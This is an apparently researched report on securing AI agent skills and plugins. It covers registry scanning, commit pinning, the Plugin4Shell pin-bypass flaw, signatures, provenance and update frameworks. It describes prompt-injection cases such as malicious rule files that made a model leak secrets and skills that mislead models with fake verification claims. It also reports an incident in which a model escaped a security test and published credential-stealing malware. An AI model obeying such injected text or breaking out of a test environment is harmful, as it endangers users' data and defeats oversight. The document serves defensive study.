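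A scanner can at least report that a skill loads instructions or code from an address its author doesn't control, or could change later. Snyk treats this as a medium risk and found it in 2.9% of ClawHub's skills and 21% of the confirmed malicious ones. Such links justify a closer look, but most skills that contain them won't be malicious.

### What registries check before publication

ClawHub does the most checking of any large public registry. The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system* reports that OpenClaw began working with VirusTotal after the discoveries of February 2026. By June, each skill was scanned by both VirusTotal and OpenClaw's own scanner, which uses a language model (GPT-5.5 by default). ClawHub also accepts only certain file types, which exclude compiled programs and archives. That rule would have kept out TrojanPony's Windows files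 regardless of the scan results, but it doesn't stop a skill that sends the user elsewhere to get the program, as ClawHavoc's did.

An attacker didn't need much expertise to get past the scanners. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports that the company's first attempt got openly malicious code through both scanners. OpenClaw may have fixed that particular weakness since.

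Skills Directory moderates submissions and applies more than 50 fixed rules. skills.sh has no real admission step. According to Holzbauer and colleagues, it adds a skill to the catalogue when someone installs it using the registry's command-line tool with usage reporting on. An attacker can therefore presumably get a skill listed by installing it. Each skill's page then shows verdicts from Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. When Liu and colleagues collected their data in January, neither skills.rest nor skillsmp.com vetted skills centrally.

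Wang and colleagues found 262 of their 400 malicious skills in the three registries that said they scanned skills: 230 on ClawHub, 25 on Skills Directory and 7 on skills.sh. These figures don't show what share of malicious skills the scans stop, because nobody counted the skills that the registries had already rejected or removed.

A marketplace may also leave flagged skills available. In March, Holzbauer and colleagues could download every ClawHub skill they found, including the thousands marked suspicious. Many of those warnings were probably false, so ClawHub could hardly have blocked every flagged skill, but it left the decision to users, who had even less information than the scanners used.

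## Does pinning a skill to one version make it safe?

A pin protects users from changes made to a skill after it was approved, as long as the agent checks that its download matches the pin. But a pin can't show that the approved text was safe, and it doesn't cover anything the skill fetches while it runs. In 2026, researchers found that four well-known coding agents followed pins without checking what they had downloaded.

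### How a pin works

With a pin, a reviewer approves particular files instead of a name. The process has five steps:

1. The reviewer reads the skill's files at one commit and records that commit's hash.
2. When a user installs the skill, the agent's software downloads the files.
3. The software works out the hash of what it received.
4. It compares the result with the recorded hash.
5. It installs the files if the two match and stops if they don't.

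A Git commit hash, usually 40 characters long, covers all the files in the snapshot, along with the author, date, message and previous commit's hash. Someone who takes over the repository can therefore pass the hash check only by sending the version that the reviewer read. Anyone who had pinned the Paperclip clones during their first week, when they were harmless, would have kept that version.

Version numbers, tags and branches offer no such protection, because the files behind a name can change, as happened with Trivy's tags. In March 2025 attackers moved the tags of tj-actions/changed-files, a build step that more than 23,000 repositories used. Teams that had pinned a commit were unaffected, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026), a contributed article that advertises a webinar by the security company Chainguard.

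A lockfile lists pins for everything a project uses, including its dependencies' own dependencies. GitHub introduced lockfiles for its automated build service in October 2026. According to *GitHub Actions の lockfile と workflow 定義がずれたとき何が起こるのか* (re_taro_, 2026), an entry gives the tag that people read and the commit that GitHub will run, even if someone later moves the tag. It also identifies the owner and the repository by number. A stranger who registers an abandoned account name gets a new number, so software that compared these numbers could detect a repository takeover.

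Before lockfiles, developers had to pin a build step by writing the full hash into their workflow file. They usually added the version number in a comment beside it, as in the "before" example in *Lock your GitHub Actions* (van Kemenade, 2026), but no software checked that the comment matched the hash. The pin also covered only the build step itself, not any further steps it called. A lockfile covers the build step and the steps it calls, and GitHub lets administrators require one (GitHub, 2026).

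These lockfiles cover build steps, but an agent could keep the same kind of list for its skills. It would also need a strict rule for handling mismatches. re_taro_ gives the example of pnpm, a JavaScript package installer, which has a mode that stops with an error if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of dependencies. An installer that instead updated the lockfile automatically would accept the changes the pin was supposed to stop.

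### Plugin4Shell: four agents that skipped the check

Plugin4Shell is AIR's name for a flaw in how Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI installed pinned plugins. All four requested the pinned commit from Git, but none checked that they had received it. They skipped the third and fourth of the five steps above.

This mattered because Git accepts a branch name, a tag or a commit hash in the same place and works out which one is meant. Git also allows almost any text as a branch name, including 40 characters that look exactly like a hash. If a branch and a commit have the same name, Git can choose the branch. An attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore name a branch after the pinned commit's hash and put different files on it. The agent would ask for the reviewed commit, install the attacker's files and report success.

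Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw. It downloaded the correct commit, then opened it using a temporary label that Git gives to whatever it has just fetched. An attacker could give the repository's main branch the same name as that label, and Gemini CLI would open the branch instead.

The repair takes one line, AIR says. After Git has put the files in place, the agent asks for the hash of the commit that is actually there and compares it with the pin:

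```
if installed_commit != pinned_commit: stop
```

AIR points out that the agent has to do this check itself. A marketplace can review a plugin and record the right hash, but the agent looks up that hash later, on the user's computer. The most a marketplace can do is accept plugins only from hosting services that forbid branch names resembling hashes. According to AIR, this effectively means accepting only GitHub, and it doesn't help with the Gemini CLI version of the flaw.

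That detail also makes the flaw less alarming than AIR's headline, which says it affected "millions of agents". To exploit it in Claude Code, Codex or Copilot, an attacker needed a plugin whose code was hosted outside GitHub. The headline figure seems to count everyone who uses the four agents, whether or not they had such a plugin. AIR also sells a plugin marketplace, and the same post says its customers were safe.

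The attacker also needed control of the plugin's repository, through a dishonest author, a stolen account or a change of owner, but people rely on pins to protect them in those situations. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an agent that updates its plugins automatically could replace a harmless plugin with a malicious one without any action by the user. Trent (2026) says in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex both update plugins by default. In Claude Code, that default applies only to Anthropic's official marketplaces, so users of other marketplaces were at risk when they installed or updated a plugin themselves, or if they had turned on automatic updates.

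AIR found the flaw in May 2026, told all four companies in June and published its findings on 17 September. The companies responded very differently:

| Agent | Fix | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Version 2.1.179 | Released 16 June |
| Codex | Version 0.146.0 | AIR confirmed the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None announced | Still unfixed on 17 September |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed this on 4 August |

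Anthropic was the quickest, but its release notes for 2.1.179 describe connection problems, scrolling and plugin loading speed, and don't mention the pin check. A user who read them would have seen no reason to update urgently. OpenAI's notes for Codex do list the change. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and began moving its consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June. Anyone who still uses Gemini CLI can't rely on its pins.

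Copilot's case is the most awkward because GitHub's own documentation describes a pinned plugin as immune to branch changes. Trent's summary, from 26 October, mentions no fix after the disclosure. In November, GitHub gave administrators a setting that makes Copilot accept skills, hooks and MCP servers only as part of plugins, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*. The setting gives companies one route to watch instead of several, but it also makes the missing check more important because everything now goes through the plugin installer.

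### A real commit from the wrong repository

Even an agent that makes the check can install a stranger's code if the pin itself is wrong, and a wrong pin is hard to spot on GitHub. GitHub stores a repository and all its forks together, so a commit that anyone adds to a fork of a popular project can be downloaded from the original project's address. The address looks right and the hash matches, but the project's maintainers have never seen the code.

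The attackers behind the Trivy break-in used this trick in March 2026. They made a malicious commit in a fork of actions/checkout, GitHub's own tool for fetching a project's files, and labelled it as a security fix. The line that named the commit had the comment "v6.0.2", like a normal release. unicrons.cloud's *SHA Pinning Is Not Enough* adds that the attackers listed Vercel's chief executive as the commit's author, since Git lets anyone enter any name there. GitHub's page for such a commit warns that it belongs to no branch of the repository, but the warning is easy to miss. In May, attackers used the same technique against another build tool, actions-cool/issues-helper, and stole credentials from projects that ran it.

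unicrons.cloud then tested whether the problem went beyond GitHub's build service. It created a small Python package and two forks, each with a harmless change, and tried to install the forks' code from the original address. The standard Python installer, pip, did so without complaint. Another installer, Poetry, refused unless the fork's owner had at some point proposed a change to the original project. That is a weak barrier, since anyone can propose a change.

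The same thing could happen in a plugin catalogue that records a GitHub address and a commit hash. Suppose someone proposes an update that changes only the hash, so that it points to a commit in a fork. A reviewer who opens the repository's front page will see the legitimate project and may approve the change. The check that fixes Plugin4Shell won't prevent this, because the agent receives exactly the commit that the catalogue lists. The reviewer has to read the files at that commit and confirm that it is on a branch of the original repository.

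Software can check where a pinned commit comes from. GitHub's new lockfiles accept a commit only if it is on a branch of the source repository, according to The Hacker News. GitHub's older policy requiring pins is much weaker because it checks only that developers have written a 40-character hash.

### What a correct pin leaves open

A pin covers only the files in the package, so it doesn't protect against a live reference. AIR's brand-landingpage skill would have passed every step of a correct pin check.

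Programs that the skill installs can change too. The Hacker News describes a pinned build step that assembles part of its software each time it runs, using whatever versions are available that day. A skill has the same problem if its script installs the newest version of a Python package. The skill's author can fix this by pinning that package and its dependencies. An MCP server that someone else runs is harder to pin. Red Hat notes that the operator can change what the server returns without making a commit, so there may be no new hash to compare.

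A pinned plugin can also give the model text that neither the plugin's author nor the user wrote. Red Hat describes how Hookify, a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace, read rule files from whatever project the user had open and passed them to the model through a trusted channel. Researchers at Pluto Security wrote five sets of malicious rules that looked like ordinary project conventions, and all five made Claude Opus 4.6 leak local secrets. Pinning Hookify would not have prevented this, because the malicious rules were in the project. Anthropic closed the report, reasoning that the user had already agreed to trust the project's folder. That position is consistent, but it means users who rely on a pin for protection must also know every other source of text the plugin reads.

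Finally, the reviewed version may be malicious. Pinning one of TrojanPony's fake skills would have preserved the malware. When GitHub (2026) released lockfiles for testing, it warned that locking a dependency doesn't show that it is safe, and advised people to review dependencies first. Reviewing skills is hard work. Red Hat gives the example of a thorough 200-line skill in which three lines, written in the same plain English as the rest, steal data.

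### Old flaws and new releases

A pin keeps out good updates as well as bad ones. Snyk found some kind of security flaw in more than a third of the skills it scanned, and anyone who pins a flawed skill keeps the flaw until they change the pin. songmu (2026), in *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応*, argues that locking versions is not enough without regular updates, and recommends Dependabot, a GitHub tool that proposes them. When Dependabot proposes a new version of a build step, it includes the lockfile change, so a person can review both before accepting them.

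Even when a skill is pinned, someone has to decide how soon to accept a new release. One option is to wait for a set period, as PyPI recommends, in the hope that other people will find any problems first. Since July 2026, Dependabot has waited three days by default before proposing a new version.

If everyone waits three days before using a new release, nobody will find its problems through use during that time. The wait then helps only if someone examines the release in another way.

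Suppose a skill has 10,000 users and its new release is malicious. 1,000 users install it at once, and the other 9,000 wait three days. Each early user has a 1 in 500 chance of noticing and reporting the attack in those three days, and a single report is enough to get the release removed before the others install it. The chance that no early user reports it is 0.998 to the power of 1,000, or about 14%. The attack therefore reaches the 1,000 early users and has a 14% chance of reaching the other 9,000, for an average of about 2,200 users.

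| Users who install at once | Chance that nobody reports it in three days | Average number of users reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10,000 |
| 100 | 82% | 8,200 |
| 500 | 37% | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 14% | 2,200 |
| 2,000 | 2% | 2,100 |
| All 10,000 | – | 10,000 |

Waiting works best here when a minority of users updates first, and those users take on the risk that protects everyone else. The 1 in 500 figure is invented, and it could be far too high for a careful attack that steals passwords without any visible effect. In that case, even 2,000 early users might notice nothing.

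Scanners can take the place of the early users. If automated checks found 90% of malicious releases within three days, everyone could wait and the average would fall to 1,000. But the scanning machine should hold nothing worth stealing, because it runs each release first. Trent recounts an incident that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which one of its models reached the real internet during a security test and published a malicious package on PyPI. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, from which the package stole credentials that gave access to other systems. A three-day wait would have protected ordinary users from this package, but not the scanner, which has to run releases during the wait.

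Three days is probably too short a wait for skills. The malicious Paperclip skills stayed up for three weeks, so a user who waited three days, or even two weeks, would still have installed them. Waiting a month would have worked in that case, but it would also delay every legitimate fix by a month. Waiting periods will probably become more useful as more people and scanners check new releases, because a wait only helps if someone finds the problem before it ends.

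Urgent security fixes need a way to skip the wait. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, three more days with the old version may be more dangerous than a release that nobody has tested. But the publisher's label can't be enough to justify skipping it, since the malicious commit in the fork of actions/checkout was also labelled as a security fix. A person has to read the change. For a skill, this may mean comparing a few paragraphs with the approved version. Most skills seldom change, so this shouldn't often be necessary, but teams that depend on the few fast-changing ones will have much more to read.

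### Which agents pin by default

None of the four agents that AIR tested seems to require a pin. They follow one if the marketplace's catalogue contains it, so the protection depends on who runs the catalogue. People who install from Anthropic's community marketplace get pins automatically, but elsewhere in Claude Code pins are optional. With the basic install command on skills.sh, the software has nothing to compare the download with.

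A common plugin format hasn't settled this question. In August 2026, GitHub, OpenAI, Microsoft and three other companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a standard that lets one plugin work in several agents. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) explains how to package skills and MCP servers but doesn't mention pins.

Companies can make up for some of this themselves. GitHub's announcement describes a setting that restricts Copilot users to marketplaces their employer has approved. On its own, the setting wouldn't stop Plugin4Shell, because an approved catalogue can still point to a repository that an outsider controls. A company could also copy each reviewed plugin into its own repository and list only those copies. An outsider would then have no branch to rename, and the company could decide when to take in a new version. Individual users who can't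 do this can at least update Claude Code or Codex to a version with the fix and prefer pinned plugins. Red Hat advises maintainers of unpinned plugins to publish tagged releases, stop anyone from moving the tags, and direct users to those releases instead of the main branch.

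## What do signatures and provenance records prove about a skill?

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key signed exactly these files. A provenance record is a signed statement of where, when and from what source a build service produced a package. Neither proves that a skill is safe, and in 2026 attackers released malicious npm packages with valid provenance records.

A signature can show whether a new version of a skill comes from the same author as the last one, if the user knows which key belongs to that author. Pins leave this question open because each one fixes a single version. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) points out that hashes can't distinguish an author's own update from an attacker's altered copy, since both differ from the old version.

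### How signing works

The author's software creates two linked keys. The author keeps the private key secret and gives out the public one. Signing and checking a skill then takes five steps:

1. The author's software computes a hash of the skill's files.
2. It uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature, a short string that the author publishes with the skill.
3. The user's software computes the hash of the files it received.
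4. It uses the public key to check that the signature matches this hash.
5. It checks that the public key belongs to someone the user has decided to trust.

If anyone changes even one character of the signed files, the fourth step fails, and only someone with the private key can make a new signature that passes. The fifth step is much harder to get right. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to checking the company's own skills, warns that "signing does not prove a skill is safe".

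| Question about a signed skill | What a valid signature shows |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the signed files? | Nobody has changed them since the signing |
| Who signed them? | Someone with this key, who may have stolen it |
| Did the signer mean well? | Nothing; the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed the version that copied users' emails |
| Were the author's systems clean? | Nothing; SolarWinds signed Orion after attackers had altered it |
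| Will the agent behave safely? | Nothing |
| Is this the newest version? | Nothing; an old version keeps its valid signature |

### Which key should a user trust?

A skill can't prove that its own key is genuine, because an attacker who replaces the skill can also replace the key. OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, a proposal from a non-profit that publishes security guidance, puts the author's public key, the signature and the hash in the same file, so an attacker could replace all three with a matching set. The format's author identity field can also point to a web domain. If the agent's software fetched the key from that domain, and the user knew which domain to expect, the attacker would have to take over the domain too.

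*Skillsign*, the ClawHub registry's security report on a signing tool, warns that editable metadata can make the tool's checks for trusted authors unreliable. ClawHub advises people not to rely on the tool's "TRUSTED" label until its developer fixes the problem, and to trust only keys they have verified independently.

Users download NVIDIA's certificate, a file that identifies its signing key, from the same GitHub repository as the skills. An intruder who could edit that repository could replace the skills, the signatures and the certificate together. Users would notice the change if they had saved the earlier certificate, but not if they download a fresh copy before every check. The agent's maker could avoid this problem by building the certificate into the agent.

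In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes that each agent keep a fixed list of trusted signers. The agent's software would load and lock the list before the agent reads anything from outside. Otherwise, instructions in a malicious skill could lead the agent to add a new signer.

### Sigstore: trusting an account instead of a key

Most people who write skills won't want to guard a private key for years. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, lets them sign with an account they already have:

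1. The author, or an automated build, logs in through a provider such as GitHub and receives an identity token, a signed statement of which account is asking.
2. The signing software creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
3. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to the account and expires after about ten minutes.
4. The software signs the files, enters the signature in a public log and deletes the private key.

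Nobody can steal the signing key a month later, because it no longer exists. The user only has to recognise the name of an account or repository, rather than a long string of characters. The user's software still has to check that name, because anyone with a GitHub account can get a certificate from Sigstore. Software that accepted every valid Sigstore signature would also accept an attacker's.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* applies this to agent cards, files in which an agent's maker describes it to other agents. The software checks the signature against Fulcio's certificate, then checks that the signer is the expected repository. The same two checks would work for a skill folder. But Sigstore makes the signer's account more valuable to thieves, because anyone who can log in to it can sign.

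### in-toto and SLSA: recording how a release came about

A signature on the finished files doesn't record what happened before the signing. The open framework in-toto adds a signed record of each step. The project's owner first signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a list of the hashes of its input and output files. The user's software checks that the right people signed and that each step started with the files the previous step produced.

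For a skill, the steps might be review, scanning and publication. If a reviewer signed one version of the folder and the publisher released another, the hashes would not match and the agent could refuse to install the skill. But the records could not show whether the reviewer had read the skill carefully.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a scale for how far users can rely on a record of how software was built. The records commonly use in-toto's format. The current version of SLSA has three levels above zero, but *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* lists four, as do many older descriptions.

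| SLSA build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The publisher supplies a record of the build | Mainly mistakes, since the publisher could forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing key away from them | Much of the tampering that could happen during the build |

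These levels matter less for skills than for ordinary packages. *skills registry threat models* (2026) explains that build provenance links a package in a registry to the source code it supposedly came from. An agent that fetches a skill directly from Git usually doesn't need that link, because it reads the same file that is in the repository. Even a level 3 record would add little for a folder of plain text. It would be more useful for a plugin that contains compiled programs. It would also help with a registry like ClawHub, which stores its own copies, because an author can upload a folder from their own computer that matches no public repository.

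### Trusted publishing: valid records on malicious packages

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity token as Sigstore, but uses it to decide who may release a package. Datadog Security Labs' *decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* describes trusted publishing as a policy on "who is allowed to publish what and from where". The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file may publish the package. When that workflow runs, GitHub issues a token, and npm exchanges it for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The project no longer has to store a long-lived publishing token like the one attackers used against LiteLLM.

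npm made the feature generally available in July 2025, as GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced. PyPI and RubyGems offer it too, according to Private Packagist's *Trusted Publishing for artifact packages*. npm also creates a provenance record automatically, but npm's *trusted publishers* says that this happens only when both the repository and the package are public. A missing record is therefore not evidence of an attack.

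On 1 June 2026, an attacker used trusted publishing to release malicious versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) explains how the packages passed every check. The attacker had access to a maintainer's GitHub account, probably through a stolen credential. Red Hat required a review for changes to the main branch, so the attacker created temporary branches instead, which lasted 1 to 73 seconds in the nine cases Proulx recovered. Each branch contained a new workflow file with the same name as the real one. npm accepted the packages because it checked the repository and the file name but not the branch or the file's contents.

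The provenance records on these packages were accurate. They even listed the temporary branches, which anyone can still see in Sigstore's public log. But users' software typically checks only that a record exists and lists the right repository. Proulx compares provenance records to the padlock in a web browser, which shows that the connection is encrypted, though many people took it to mean that the website was trustworthy.

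PyPI has the same weakness because its settings don't include a branch either. On both registries, a maintainer can require a GitHub environment, which can restrict publishing to chosen branches, but few projects do. npm also offers staged publishing, which holds a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. Proulx thinks staged publishing would have stopped the attack, but it is optional too. According to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), maintainers can now approve a staged release only after a malware scan has finished.

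In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on another compromised npm package, besides Red Hat's, that had a valid provenance record. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, doesn't recommend automated publishing for everyone. Its *publishing securely on npm* says that the most secure option for critical libraries with a few trusted maintainers is to publish from a maintainer's own computer, with strong personal login. It argues that automated pipelines have more hidden parts that can go wrong.

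### The npm flaw of October 2026

The Red Hat attacker needed access to a maintainer's account, but Bloom Security found a flaw that could have let a stranger publish someone else's package without stealing anything. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that npm had identified each trusted repository by its name and its owner's name. GitHub's identity token also contained permanent ID numbers for the owner and the repository, but npm didn't check them.

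If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, a stranger could claim its old name, add a workflow file with the right name, and receive permission to publish the package. The package also got a valid provenance record. The record named the stranger's repository, which had the same name as the original, so a user who compared the names would have seen a match.

Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, with over a million combined downloads a month. The count excludes repositories whose old names GitHub had blocked from reuse. Bloom's researchers carried out the full attack on their own package but don't know whether anyone has used the flaw against a real one. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, adds that Bloom stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the affected packages. This shows that agents try to install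 such packages, but not that this one was malicious.

Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. Each new trusted publishing setting now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish a release. The first successful release ties the setting to the repository's permanent identity. It is unclear from GitHub's statement to Zorz whether GitHub also tied older settings to those identities.

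This is the same weakness that let strangers claim the addresses of skills whose authors had renamed their accounts. A Sigstore check could have it too if the agent's software looked only at the repository name in the certificate. Each of these checks needs to use the permanent number.

### What a skill's signature should cover

A signature over SKILL.md alone would stay valid if an attacker changed a script that the agent runs when following SKILL.md, or a reference document such as the installation guide in the Paperclip clones. NVIDIA therefore signs every file and subfolder in the skill's directory and stores the signature in a separate file, skill.oms.sig.

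The check should also fail if someone has added a file. Otherwise a signed script could load a malicious file from the same folder, as TrojanPony's signed updater did. NVIDIA's guide recommends a strict check that rejects added files, but an example command in the blog post introducing its signed skills ignores unsigned files. A user who copied that command would not get the full protection.

Metere would sign the skill's contents together with a manifest that states the signer, a version number and what the skill may do. The version number lets the agent reject a release older than one it has already seen. A signed name and expected source are also important, because without them an attacker could offer one skill that an author had signed under another skill's name.

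Signing a skill, like pinning it, doesn't cover the contents of pages that the skill links to and the agent fetches at runtime. The agent would have to refuse instructions from those pages or accept them only if they are signed separately.

Installers can also break signatures by accident. GitHub (2026) introduced a command, gh skill, that writes a skill's repository, version and hash into SKILL.md during installation. GitHub calls this "portable provenance" because the information stays with the file when someone copies it, but anyone who edits the file can also edit the information. Adding the information also changes SKILL.md. NVIDIA tells users to check the folder after installation, when a strict check would fail even if nobody had tampered with the skill. The installer could avoid this by storing the information in a separate file outside the signed folder.

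### Who should sign

An author's signature shows who released the skill, while a registry's signature can show that the registry accepted the files under the skill's name. A company or security team that has reviewed the skill can add its own signature to show which version it reviewed. Users need to know whose signature they are checking, since a registry may have accepted a skill that nobody there has read.

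*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes a protocol for communication between agents. When an agent installs a skill under this protocol, its software checks the distributor's signature and, if there is one, a registry's endorsement. NVIDIA scans and reviews its skills before signing them, but because it also wrote them, an outside review would be more independent.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes putting the hashes of all an agent's skills and tools into the agent's certificate. If any hash changed, the agent would lose its access until someone issued a new certificate. But for tools whose code is private, the hash covers only the public description. The operator of such a tool could start copying users' emails, as postmark-mcp did, without changing the hash.

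### Who signs skills now

By December 2026, signing was still uncommon for skills, and each organisation had its own approach.

| Organisation | What it offers or proposes | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Signs the skills in its own catalogue | Describes this as an experiment; covers only its own skills |
| ClawHub | Trusted publishing for plugins | Its publishing workflow for skills uses a stored token |
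| GitHub | Hashes and optional locked releases through gh skill | The announcement doesn't include author signatures |
| OWASP | A skill format with fields for a key and a signature | Recommends signatures but doesn't list them as a required field |

The information on ClawHub comes from OpenClaw's *Publishing*, which describes no signing step for skills. ClawHub's trusted publishing for plugins checks the repository, the workflow's file name and, if the publisher has chosen one, the GitHub environment. The guide mentions neither the branch nor GitHub's permanent ID numbers, the two details that npm failed to check. *skills registry threat models* calls it odd that a registry would protect plugins, which obviously run code, but not skills, which enter the agent's instructions.

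OWASP's advice has been inconsistent. In a draft of its list of the ten main risks for skills, it told registries to require signatures and users to reject unsigned skills. But its skill format says only that a manifest should have a signature when the author distributes the skill for real use. The format's required fields include a hash but no signature, and a hash in an unsigned file offers little protection because an attacker can recalculate it. *The skill layer is a dependency problem without a lockfile* reports that OWASP published version 1.0 of its risk list on 17 August with working code for signing and pinning.

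### Does text need signing if people can read it?

Users usually have to trust a compiled program's maker about what it does, but anyone can open a skill and read it. If a user reads and understands the whole folder, a signature adds little to their judgement of that version. This is the best argument for treating text differently from code, but it depends on people rereading every file after each update. Few will do that for 30 skills, and invisible characters can hide content even from those who do. *skills registry threat models* says that the curators of some marketplaces check names and descriptions but never the files.

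Knowing who wrote a text is sometimes more important than knowing who wrote a program. A reader can't tell from the presentation skill's text whether "our central server" belongs to the user's company or to an attacker, but could tell from the company's signature on the skill. Adversa AI, a security company, calls a skill "prose that executes". That is a fair description when an agent has access to someone's files and email, so an organisation has as much reason to sign its skills as its programs.

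### Does signing give people false confidence?

If users think "signed" means "safe", signing could make them less careful. An attacker can sign a malicious skill as easily as an honest author can sign a useful one. Requiring every author to sign would therefore have different effects on the attacks of recent years:

| Attack | Likely effect of requiring the author's signature |
|---|---|
| Takeover of an abandoned repository name | Stops it if the software checks a key or a permanent number instead of the name |
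| LiteLLM | Stops it if the attackers couldn't also reach the signing key |
| Shai-Hulud | Stops it only if the worm couldn't sign from the developer's machine |
| event-stream | Probably none, because the new maintainer had permission to publish |
| postmark-mcp | None, because the developer made the malicious change |
| Paperclip clones | None, unless users noticed that Paperclip's makers had not signed them |
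| brand-landingpage | None, because the skill's files never changed |

Signing protects against outsiders who pass off their files as someone else's. It does little against a dishonest author or a thief who can sign as the author. It is still useful, because outsiders took over or impersonated real projects in several of these attacks. But the agent should show the signer's name and the date instead of a green tick, which people could take to mean the skill is safe.

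Models can also be misled by false claims of verification. *skills registry threat models* cites a study in which four models chose between an ordinary skill and an adversarial copy that did the same job, and picked the copy 77.6% of the time on average. Any author can write "officially verified" in a skill's description, and such phrases were among the things that made models more likely to choose a skill. ClawHub bans "verified" and "trusted" as topic labels, but that ban doesn't cover descriptions. The model should learn whether a signature is valid from the software that checked it, never from the skill's own text.

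Metere argues that an agent should treat even a signed skill as untrusted code until someone has examined what it does. Until then, the agent would ask the user before any action it can't undo, such as sending an email. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, Metere (2026) also proposes that skill authors attach signed evidence that the skill stays within its declared permissions. The agent's software would recheck this evidence instead of trusting the author. The check could show that a skill uses only the email tool it asked for, but not that it sends only the emails the user would want.

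## How can an update channel survive a stolen key or a hijacked server?

A publisher can limit the damage from a stolen key or a hijacked server by dividing the right to release among several keys, putting an expiry date on every signed list of files, and keeping the most powerful keys offline. Neither a stolen key nor a hijacked server is then enough to release new text. A plain signature lacks these protections, so one stolen key defeats it and it stays valid on old versions indefinitely. Security researchers developed these methods for ordinary software, but the methods also suit instruction files well because they don't depend on what a file contains.

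### Attacks that leave the signature intact

*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. Linux distributions usually rely on mirrors, which are servers run by outside organisations that hold copies of every package. The researchers invented a company called Lockdown Hosting, rented a server for $200 a month and applied to run official mirrors for five distributions. All five accepted, and military and government computers were soon among the computers connecting to the mirrors.

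A mirror's operator doesn't have the key that signs packages but does decide which files each visitor gets. That is enough for several kinds of attack, all of which would also work on skills:

| Attack | What the server sends | Example with a skill |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary replacement | A file the attacker wrote | New instructions to copy the user's passwords |
| Rollback | An old version with a valid signature | A version that sends error reports to a web domain the author has since given up |
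| Freeze | The same version long after a newer one exists | A flawed version that the author has already fixed |
| Mixed versions | Valid files from different releases | A new SKILL.md with an old reference document that allowed payments of any size |

Three of the ten package managers checked no signatures, so a mirror could send them anything. All ten were open to freeze attacks, in which a mirror keeps sending an old list of packages. According to the University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers*, signatures don't prevent this because the user's computer can tell that the distribution signed the list, but not whether the list is out of date.

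*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) examines what happens when an attacker can also sign files. In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that signed packages for the Fedora distribution. Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have had. At about the same time, an attacker got Red Hat's systems to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote login program. Red Hat had no secure way to tell users' computers to stop trusting those versions.

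### The four roles of The Update Framework

Researchers designed The Update Framework (TUF) on the assumption that attackers will steal some of the keys. TUF has four main roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file. A role can require a threshold of signatures, such as two from a set of three keys, so a thief with only one key can't sign for it.

The root role lists the trusted keys for every role, including its own. Its own keys stay offline and are rarely used. The updating software comes with a copy of the root file, so it never has to rely on the server to identify trusted keys.

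The targets role lists the files that users may install, with the length and hash of each. It can also delegate, letting another set of keys sign for some of the files. A registry could use this to let each author sign only for their own skills. *Diplomat* (2016) describes a later design for registries that uses this kind of delegation. It analysed requests to PyPI and found that the design could protect over 99% of users even if an attacker controlled PyPI undetected for a month.

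The snapshot role lists the current version number of every targets file, which prevents a server from mixing files from different releases. The timestamp role identifies the newest snapshot. An automated process regularly re-signs the timestamp file with a short expiry date, so a server that stops passing on updates soon has only expired files to offer. This process needs the timestamp key online, so that key is the easiest to steal, but a thief can do the least with it.

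The updating software checks the files in this order:

1. It looks for a newer root file. It accepts one only if the version number is exactly one higher and enough holders of both the old and the new root keys have signed it. It repeats this until it finds no newer file, then checks that the last one hasn't expired.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date. The version must not be lower than the one it saw last time.
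3. It downloads the snapshot file, compares it with the hash in the timestamp file, and checks the signature and expiry date. It stops if any targets file has dropped to a lower version or vanished from the list.
4. It downloads the targets file, checks that the version matches the snapshot, counts the signatures and checks the expiry date.
5. It downloads the file the user wants, up to the listed length, and compares the hash. Only then can other software use the file.

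The root file comes first because its owners may have replaced the keys for the later steps. A computer that has been off for a year can still follow the chain of root files from the old keys to the current ones.

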